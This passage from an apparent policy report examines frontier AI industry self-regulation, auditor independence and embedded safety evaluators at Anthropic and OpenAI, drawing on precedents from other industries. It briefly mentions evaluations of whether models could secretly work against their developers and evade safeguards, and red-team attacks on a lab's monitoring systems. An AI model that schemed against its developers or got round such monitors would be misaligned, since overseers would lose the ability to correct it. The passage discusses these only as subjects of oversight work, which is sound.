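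The Frontier Model Forum's publications may matter more than its grants. Its *Publications* page lists six issue briefs between January and July 2026, on subjects such as AI agent security and incident reporting. An earlier brief described an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities should require further assessment or stronger safeguards. If governments defer to industry consensus, as the expert in the study by Wei and colleagues said, a brief like this could become the starting point for law. It might be a good starting point, and the Forum did consult outside biosafety experts, but the Forum's members have the final say over the document.

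When he testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, said that he would not advocate specific measures. However, his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law. Both suggestions are sensible and would suit the Forum's members. The case shows that a ban on lobbying does little to restrict a body whose expert advice lawmakers want anyway.

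On the public evidence, the Forum is clearly not independent of the labs. Capture remains unproven, because nobody outside the Forum has seen a strong proposal that its members removed.

### Sharing information about Chinese rivals

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who were copying their models. Such sharing directly serves the members' commercial interests. The copying method is called distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a cheaper model on them. Labs often do this with their own models, and they call it adversarial when somebody does it covertly and against their terms of use.

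First-hand sources confirm much of Bloomberg's report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published on 23 February 2026, covers the subject but names no country or company. In June Meserole told Congress that "foreign rivals" could use the technique to speed up their own AI development. He also confirmed that the Forum runs a private channel for information about threats and that all six members are party to the agreement behind it. He did not say that members had used the channel against Chinese labs. That claim still rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but it is plausible because the agreement covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models.

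The labs benefit if they can stop competitors from copying expensive work. The Forum's stated reason for preventing copying is safety, because a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can then misuse it if the copier releases it openly. This is a serious argument, and protecting models from such attacks falls within the Forum's declared purpose. The reported cooperation therefore does not by itself show that the members have diverted the Forum from that purpose.

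It would be more troubling if the channel worked well only when the members' interests matched the public's. A lab has a strong reason to report a Chinese company that copies its model, and much less reason to report that its own safeguards have failed. The Forum could address this concern without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many warnings were about outside attacks and how many were about faults in a member's own systems.

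### Cohere's charge

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, went further than most critics in a blog post on 13 September 2026, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted by The Straits Times.

The labs had already made most of their case. In July Hassabis had explained why he expected industry to supply most of the money. The day before Gomez's post, Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver from the government, which is different from a secret agreement. Two days after the post, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the standards body with Anthropic and Google. These arguments explain why the labs want such a body and would pay for it, but not why three large American companies should design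 it without the smaller ones.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier proposal for private oversight of AI, argues in the labs' favour that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that many other groups, including lawyers, teachers and media companies, might try to steer a central AI regulator for their own ends. But it concedes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage, and a standards body they had designed themselves would give them another opportunity.

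Gomez has his own interests, since Cohere competes with the companies he accused. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture for this reason. Gomez could still be right. Cohere signed the Paris call in November alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it objects more to who writes the rules than to having common rules.

"Exclusion", the danger Stigler described, is probably a better word than "cartel" for what Gomez fears from a standards body, because a cartel usually fixes prices or limits output. One expert interviewed in 2024 thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. This may be true for a company trying to build the most powerful model in the world, but it is less true for one that sells smaller models to businesses. Gomez would have good evidence for his complaint if SAFA required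 the same expensive tests of every developer, whatever the risk of its models, and SAFA's founders voted down an exemption for less capable models.

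## Auditor independence: who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An auditor could collect much of the evidence about the labs that outsiders lack. Several organisations already test the labs' models, and since October 2026 a few have worked inside the labs. But an auditor needs money, information and permission to do its job, and a lab that supplies these can influence the findings without asking for a particular result.

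### Four ways to depend on the company under audit

An auditor can depend on the company it audits in four ways:

- Money: the company pays the auditor's fee, gives it other work, or may do so in future.
- Access: the company decides which models, records and employees the auditor sees, and whether it may come back.
- Permission to publish: the auditor needs the company's consent to release its findings or the evidence for them.
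- Personal ties: the auditor's staff are friends, relatives or former colleagues of the company's staff, or hope to work there one day.

A lab can influence an auditor through payment, access or control over publication, and removing one of these does not remove the others. A charity funded by donations does not need a lab's money, but it still needs the lab's permission to examine an unreleased model. If its researchers have built their careers on studying such models, losing access could hurt them as much as losing a client hurts an accountant.

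An audit affects only the lab unless the auditor may publish the findings, and a lab has little to fear from an unfavorable report that its rivals never see.

Personal ties are the hardest to remove because many of the people who can judge a frontier lab's work have worked at one. These ties can lead to cultural capture, but they also give auditors knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere.

Most of the research from other industries is about money. In financial auditing, the law and professional standards largely determine what auditors may see and must report, so researchers have had less reason to study access and publication.

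### The polluting plants of Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, the plants most likely to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. For years each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In "Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described what happened when they and the Board changed this arrangement for some plants but not others.

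Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, so the plant had no control over their income.
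- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings were.

Under the old rules, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just under the limit.

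Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. So the firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, and the new rules gave them a reason to report what they found.

Average pollution at the plants under the new rules then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the Board seldom punished small violations but could close a plant for a large one.

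The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements, and honest audits might not have reduced pollution if the Board had lacked the power to close plants. The Board still found the results convincing enough to introduce random assignment of auditors in 2015.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

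Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses this gap by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same 797 corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

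While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy cannot easily explain why the difference disappeared, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or that had lower credit quality, where an issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating. The higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too strict before, but a general correction should have raised ratings on the other bonds as well.

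In "Monitoring Global Supply Chains" (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

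The auditors in this study were not randomly assigned, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. Factories may have fixed some problems between visits, and those that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways not recorded in the data. Still, the finding about payment agrees with the other two studies, which used quite different methods.

### A market with few labs and few evaluators

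Only about half a dozen labs train the most capable models, and not many more organisations can examine those models in depth. Having so few of both changes which of these remedies would work.

Central payment carries over most easily because it does not need a large market. Each lab could pay into a fund in proportion to its size, and somebody other than the labs could choose the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), named pooled industry funding as one way to pay for auditing at scale. The fund would need rules that stop labs from withholding their share when they dislike a report.

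Random assignment would work poorly for AI labs. In Gujarat, an auditor that offended one plant could expect its next job to come from a different one. With so few labs, an evaluator would meet the same lab again within a year or two and still have reason to stay on good terms with it. Evaluators are also specialists. A group that tests whether models could help make biological weapons can't replace one that studies models' internal workings, so a lottery would often pick the wrong one. Having an outside body choose the evaluator would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

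Back-checks could work for some parts of an evaluation. If a lab keeps a copy of a model, a second team can repeat a test on it and compare the results. Interviews are harder to repeat, because employees may answer differently once they know what the first team wrote.

The bond study comes closest to AI in having few auditors, since Moody's and S&P dominated the ratings market. It suggests that being well known does not by itself protect an auditor from the influence of fees. The danger may be greater in AI, because an evaluator has far fewer clients than a rating agency.

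Rotating auditors between sites would help keep them from growing too familiar with the people they audit, but Short and her co-authors also found that inexperienced auditors miss things. A researcher who has spent a year learning one lab's systems will see problems that a newcomer would overlook, but may also have made friends there. An evaluator with enough staff could keep a few experienced people on each team and rotate the rest.

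### When accountants checked each other

American accountants tried to solve the problem with a coalition of auditors. After corporate scandals in the 1970s, members of Congress threatened to regulate the profession directly. In 1977 the accountants' professional institute set up a section for firms that audited public companies. Its members agreed to peer review, in which another accounting firm examined their quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board of respected outsiders, paid for by the firms' dues, monitored the reviews and could criticise but not punish.

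Clients apparently learned something from peer reviews of audit firms. In "The Credibility of Self-Regulation" (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. But critics pointed out that none of the largest firms had failed a review in more than twenty years. There were only a few such firms, each knew that another would one day review it, and all of them would have suffered if the public had stopped trusting big auditors.

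The Board's dependence on the firms' money became obvious in 2000. Investigators had found thousands of cases of PricewaterhouseCoopers staff holding forbidden investments in companies the firm audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted the Board to examine whether other firms were following the rules. The professional institute's section refused to pay for those reviews, which showed that the firms could stop an inquiry into themselves by refusing to fund it. The Board got a stronger charter the next year.

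The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. At about the time of the bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche completed a peer review of Andersen and gave it a passing grade. In January 2002, the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new oversight body without consulting the Public Oversight Board, whose members then voted to dissolve the Board. That July, Congress passed a law that took the inspection of public companies' auditors away from the profession.

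This coalition of auditors lasted about 25 years, and the firms did not leave it or set up a rival. It stayed active under the same name while failing at its task. The firms' refusal to fund the Board's reviews is better evidence of capture than anything known about the Frontier Model Forum, because the firms themselves acted to stop the inquiry. But this was one episode, and the gentle reviews could have come from professional courtesy as much as from a wish to mislead the public.

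If the members of a coalition of AI evaluators took no money from the labs, they would differ from the accountants in an important way. But if they reviewed each other's work, they would have the same reason to be lenient.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, evaluators tested models from outside the labs. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking and work on biological problems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, took part in this testing from the beginning. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's earlier evaluations as informal pilots and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

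On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company as embedded evaluators. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

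Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

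METR can publish its judgement of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.

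OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering what it calls embedded assessments by four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and will test the systems that monitor models.
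- Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help to monitor and correct training runs.

Apollo's terms are the best known. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) adds that Apollo may look only at agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to employees OpenAI has selected, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering.

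| Arrangement | Payment | Access | Right to publish | Duration | Power to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no money from AI companies | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions | Open; an earlier inquiry was planned for eight weeks | Anthropic can stop granting access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | One review | Anthropic decides whether to extend it |
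| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed claims, models and staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence | Four months | OpenAI decides whether to extend it |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | One large training run and monitoring records | Reports planned; terms unclear | Two assessments | OpenAI decides whether to extend it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Reports planned; terms unclear | A first phase | OpenAI decides whether to extend it |
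| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Internal workings of models in training | Will publish some findings | A first phase | OpenAI decides whether to extend it |

The last column is nearly the same throughout because these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

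Goodfire's arrangement is the furthest from an audit. OpenAI names its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that a lab might buy has reason to please that lab, although Goodfire's refusal suggests it values its independence.

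### Whether METR can check Anthropic

METR has greatly reduced its financial dependence on AI labs. It lives on donations and refuses funding from the companies it evaluates and their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, so it could reject a lab's terms and still pay its staff. METR discloses that it accepts free access and computing credit for its tests. These are useful gifts, but without them an evaluator would have to pay the lab to examine it.

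Critics have concentrated on personal ties instead. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano led after leaving OpenAI. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion piece, repeats a New York Post report that Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei. The opinion piece also points to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Holden Karnofsky, who founded two organisations in that movement, works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela. El Destape reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised similar connections.

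These facts show that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small community, but not that METR has softened a finding. Many of the ties run through third parties. METR also employs former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so ties alone do not give it a reason to favour Anthropic over its competitors.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts in its favour. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR objected to a survey of Anthropic's staff because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked ways AI research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. In March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some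 of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

METR criticises Anthropic in public. But a bad review of one section of a report does a company little harm, and Anthropic kept giving METR access afterwards. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release, and Anthropic had to choose between releasing it and keeping METR's good opinion.

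Six people can read only so much, even if they have no ties to the company they evaluate. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotate them. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while something important goes unread. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. They may both be right, since six people can find serious problems but can't certify that there are no others.

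An outsider could test for bias by giving the same evidence to METR and to an evaluator with no connection to Anthropic, without telling either what the other had concluded. If METR consistently judged Anthropic more favourably than the other evaluator did, but didn't do the same for other labs, the critics would have a strong case.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

On 12 September 2026, after Amodei promised to let in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

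Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good partners and deserves some credit for acting without being forced to, but he argues that the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the agreements to its duties under the White House Accord and did not mention that promise. This looks to him like a retreat from a strong commitment to a weaker one, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

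Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, gives more specific reasons. She says the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. None can read staff messages on the company's Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation.

Apollo's rule about quoting is more unusual. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. It also means that an employee who has a warning but no documents cannot get it published in full against the company's wishes. Readers would learn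 only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replied to National Public Radio that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. UA.News reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

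Apollo's access to unreleased models and training records is much better than what evaluators had a year earlier, and OpenAI's answer gives good reasons for starting small. But the answer does little to show that OpenAI has kept its promise. An employee can usually speak to a colleague without asking permission, and Anthropic had already shown in October that a lab could come much closer to what Altman had described.

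### Common terms for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to supply the missing standards. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. They called on all frontier AI companies to meet at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. The labs do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and do not make payment depend on the findings.
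2. Each lab embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak freely to the company's board and publish their findings, methods and terms of access, subject only to a redaction process with a time limit.
4. The lab does not retaliate against them for unwelcome findings, and their funding is secure if it tries.
5. They get the access of a senior employee who does similar work, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk privately to relevant staff.

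None of the arrangements in the table clearly meets all five conditions. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest, but Anthropic withholds its model architecture, which belongs to the company, not its customers. SecureBio's need for approval conflicts with the third condition, and Apollo's list of approved employees with the fifth. Anthropic also works with Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards, so it is hard to count Faculty as an evaluator that has no other significant business with the lab.

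The Forum also maintains AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The letter links to early uses of the standard by Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

It is less clear who would enforce these conditions. The letter doesn't list the Forum's member organisations or describe how they make decisions. Its signatories include Transluce head Jacob Steinhardt, METR policy staff member Charles Foster and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but all of them signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't commit any organisation. To judge whether the Forum could hold its members to common terms, an outsider would need to know who votes, who funds it and whether it can expel a member that accepts weaker terms.

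AVERI approaches the problem by grading audits. In "Frontier AI Auditing" (2026), Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. The paper recommends that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones aim next for AAL-2, which requires deeper access. The two highest levels are not yet practical.

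Such grades would make it harder for a lab to advertise a brief test as a full audit. But they describe only how thoroughly an auditor looked, and a thorough auditor can still depend on the company for its income. AVERI separately refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. According to MINT Research, Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. Like METR, AVERI accepts free use of models, which it gets from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

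Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's website, recommends giving auditors access through secure enclaves, protected computing environments where they can examine sensitive material without taking it away. This could remove the fear of leaks, a common reason for refusing access, but it would not help if the lab was really worried about what the auditors might find.

### Refusing work together

Evaluators could bargain collectively, as workers do, by refusing to work with any lab that rejects their minimum conditions. A joint refusal might succeed because labs want credible evaluators to vouch for them and have few to choose from.

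A joint refusal of limited access would be fragile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluator values full access at 10, limited access at 4 and no access at 0. If they all refuse limited access and the lab gives in with probability p, refusing is worth 10p to each, which is better than accepting only if p is above 0.4. Once one evaluator accepts, the lab can announce an outside evaluation and needs the others less. If p then falls to 0.2, refusing is worth only 2, so the rest accept too. Each evaluator's choice therefore depends mainly on what it expects the others to do.

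Several things would tempt a member to break ranks:

- The first group inside a lab gets unreleased models to study, attention for its reports and an advantage in recruiting.
- A small evaluator may need the work, or the grants that follow from being close to a lab, more than METR does.
- An evaluator may sincerely believe that a limited inspection now will protect the public better than a perfect one that never happens.

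An evaluator who accepts weak terms from a lab can think of it as a duty, whereas a worker who crosses a picket line in a strike over pay knows he is helping himself at the others' expense. So the people who worry most about AI may find it hardest to walk away from a dangerous lab.

In autumn 2026, evaluators seem not to have been ready to refuse work that came with limited access. In November, two months after Steinhardt and Foster signed the letter, Transluce and METR accepted assessments at OpenAI, where no assessor could read the company's internal messages. This broke no promise, because the signatories had only said what labs should provide. Transluce and METR may also have judged that these narrower projects did not need the access of a full embedded evaluator.

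Even if every member of the Forum refused, a lab could get around the refusal by hiring someone else. Large consulting firms have the staff and would want the business, as Accenture's work with Anthropic shows. The lab would then have an evaluator less independent than the Forum's members, unless customers, investors or governments insisted on the Forum's conditions.

American competition law is another obstacle to evaluators jointly refusing work. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Evaluators who jointly refused work to get higher fees would be in a similar position. A joint refusal to protect their independence would be easier to defend, but a good motive may not be enough. In 1986 the Court ruled against Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, although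 the dentists said they were protecting their patients' care.

Evaluators can get some of the benefit of a joint refusal if each sets its own terms and publishes them. METR did this on 14 October, when it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. Nobody outside the talks can say whether METR's firmness, the publicity or Amodei's own pledge changed Anthropic's position.

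A strong evaluator can apparently get good terms from a willing lab by itself. Weaker evaluators would gain more from acting together, but they are also the most likely to accept a poor offer. The Forum could help them, without forbidding anyone to take the work, by publishing a comparison of every embedded arrangement with the Forum's five conditions, based on terms each evaluator had disclosed. If a lab then presented a narrow inspection as employee-level access, the comparison would contradict its claim.

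## Outside enforcement, and what it adds to an industry body

A published comparison can embarrass a lab, but it carries no fine and doesn't keep the lab's model off the market. Many scholars of self-regulation think industry bodies discipline their members only when somebody outside can punish the members or the body itself. Responsible Care, whose codes had no such outside enforcement, fits this view. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and clothing brands have all belonged to bodies with stronger outside enforcement.

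### How large a penalty has to be

The repeated game described earlier gives a rough idea of the penalty needed. T, R and P are again a firm's earnings from cheating, from joint restraint and after a breakdown, q is the chance of detection, and d is the weight on the next period. If an outside authority fines every cheat it detects an amount F, the firm keeps its promise if

T − R ≤ q·F + d·q·(R − P)/(1 − d).

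In the earlier example with T = 9, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.7, certain detection alone was not enough to make the firm keep its promise. Adding a fine of about 1.3, less than half of what the firm earns in a normal period, is enough. If the authority detects only one cheat in four, the fine has to be about 19, more than six periods' earnings, so fines are a poor substitute for inspection.

An outside penalty is also more credible than the labs' threat to resume racing, because a regulator can fine one lab without ending the others' restraint.

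### Stockbrokers who have to belong

FINRA, the model for SAFA, grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Congress passed a law in 1938 that let stockbrokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision, and they founded NASD the next year. Nobody had to join at first, but members could deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. From the 1960s, the SEC directly supervised firms that hadn't joined. Congress ended that option in 1983, and nearly every firm that trades securities with the public now has to be a member. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

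A chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals, but a broker that FINRA expels loses its right to deal with the public. The SEC, in turn, approves most of FINRA's rules after public comment, hears appeals from the members FINRA punishes, and can censure FINRA or remove its officers.

This supervision may be legally required. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not use so much power without government supervision. Labs that wanted FINRA's powers would therefore probably have to accept a supervisor like the SEC.

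SEC supervision did not stop dealers from capturing NASD. In the early 1990s NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and investors paid for it whenever they traded.

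Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Within days, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco, Amgen and Apple shares began quoting odd eighths, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. Dealers would have had no reason to change so suddenly if their earlier quotes had simply reflected the economics of their trade.

The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in 1996, and they settled. Private lawsuits cost the industry about $1 billion. An SEC inquiry found that NASD had seen signs of the practice and done little about it. Meanwhile, NASD had vigorously pursued small firms whose customers made money by trading against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The large dealers had wanted this crackdown and had great influence on NASD's committees. This meets the definition of capture used here, because NASD repeatedly favoured the dealers it was supposed to restrain,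 and the dealers had worked for that result.

The SEC had full authority over NASD and still missed the problem for years. Two academics found it because the quotes were on record. But once the evidence was public, the SEC could demand NASD's internal documents, censure it and make it spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. NASD also separated its regulators from the Nasdaq market and gave more board seats to people from outside the industry. No authority has similar standing powers over the Frontier Model Forum.

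### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electricity companies feared that another accident anywhere would close all their reactors. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' shared risk.

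INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches employees at work and reports privately to the plant's chief executive. INPO gives each plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives hear how their plants compare at a closed annual meeting, and Rees found that they strongly disliked doing badly in front of their peers. A bad rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets them. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

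The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can shut a plant down, which INPO cannot do. This power mattered at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then reviewed Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan and blamed the company's senior management. INPO's president, Zack Pate, pressed this criticism on the company early in 1988, and its two top executives soon left. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

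Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the regulator acted. The regulator had evidence that operators were asleep. INPO's staff, who had run plants themselves, could also tell the directors that the trouble came from the top.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and every plant belonged to INPO, leaving none for comparison. INPO and the NRC also both missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

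According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk proposed that competing AI labs test one another's models before release, which would be something like INPO's peer inspections. Nuclear companies in the 1980s could easily lend each other inspectors because most had a local monopoly, so a visiting manager learned nothing that would win customers. But an OpenAI engineer who examined an unreleased Anthropic model would be studying a direct competitor's product. The labs also have no equivalent of the NRC to act if a lab ignored the results.

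### Two answers to a factory collapse

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands responded with two rival safety programmes. More than 200 companies, mostly European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates. A smaller group of mainly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

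| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who governed it | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of brand executives and outside members, with an independent chair |
| Unions | Parties to the contract | Advisers only |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration, which courts could enforce | No right for unions to take a brand to arbitration |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |

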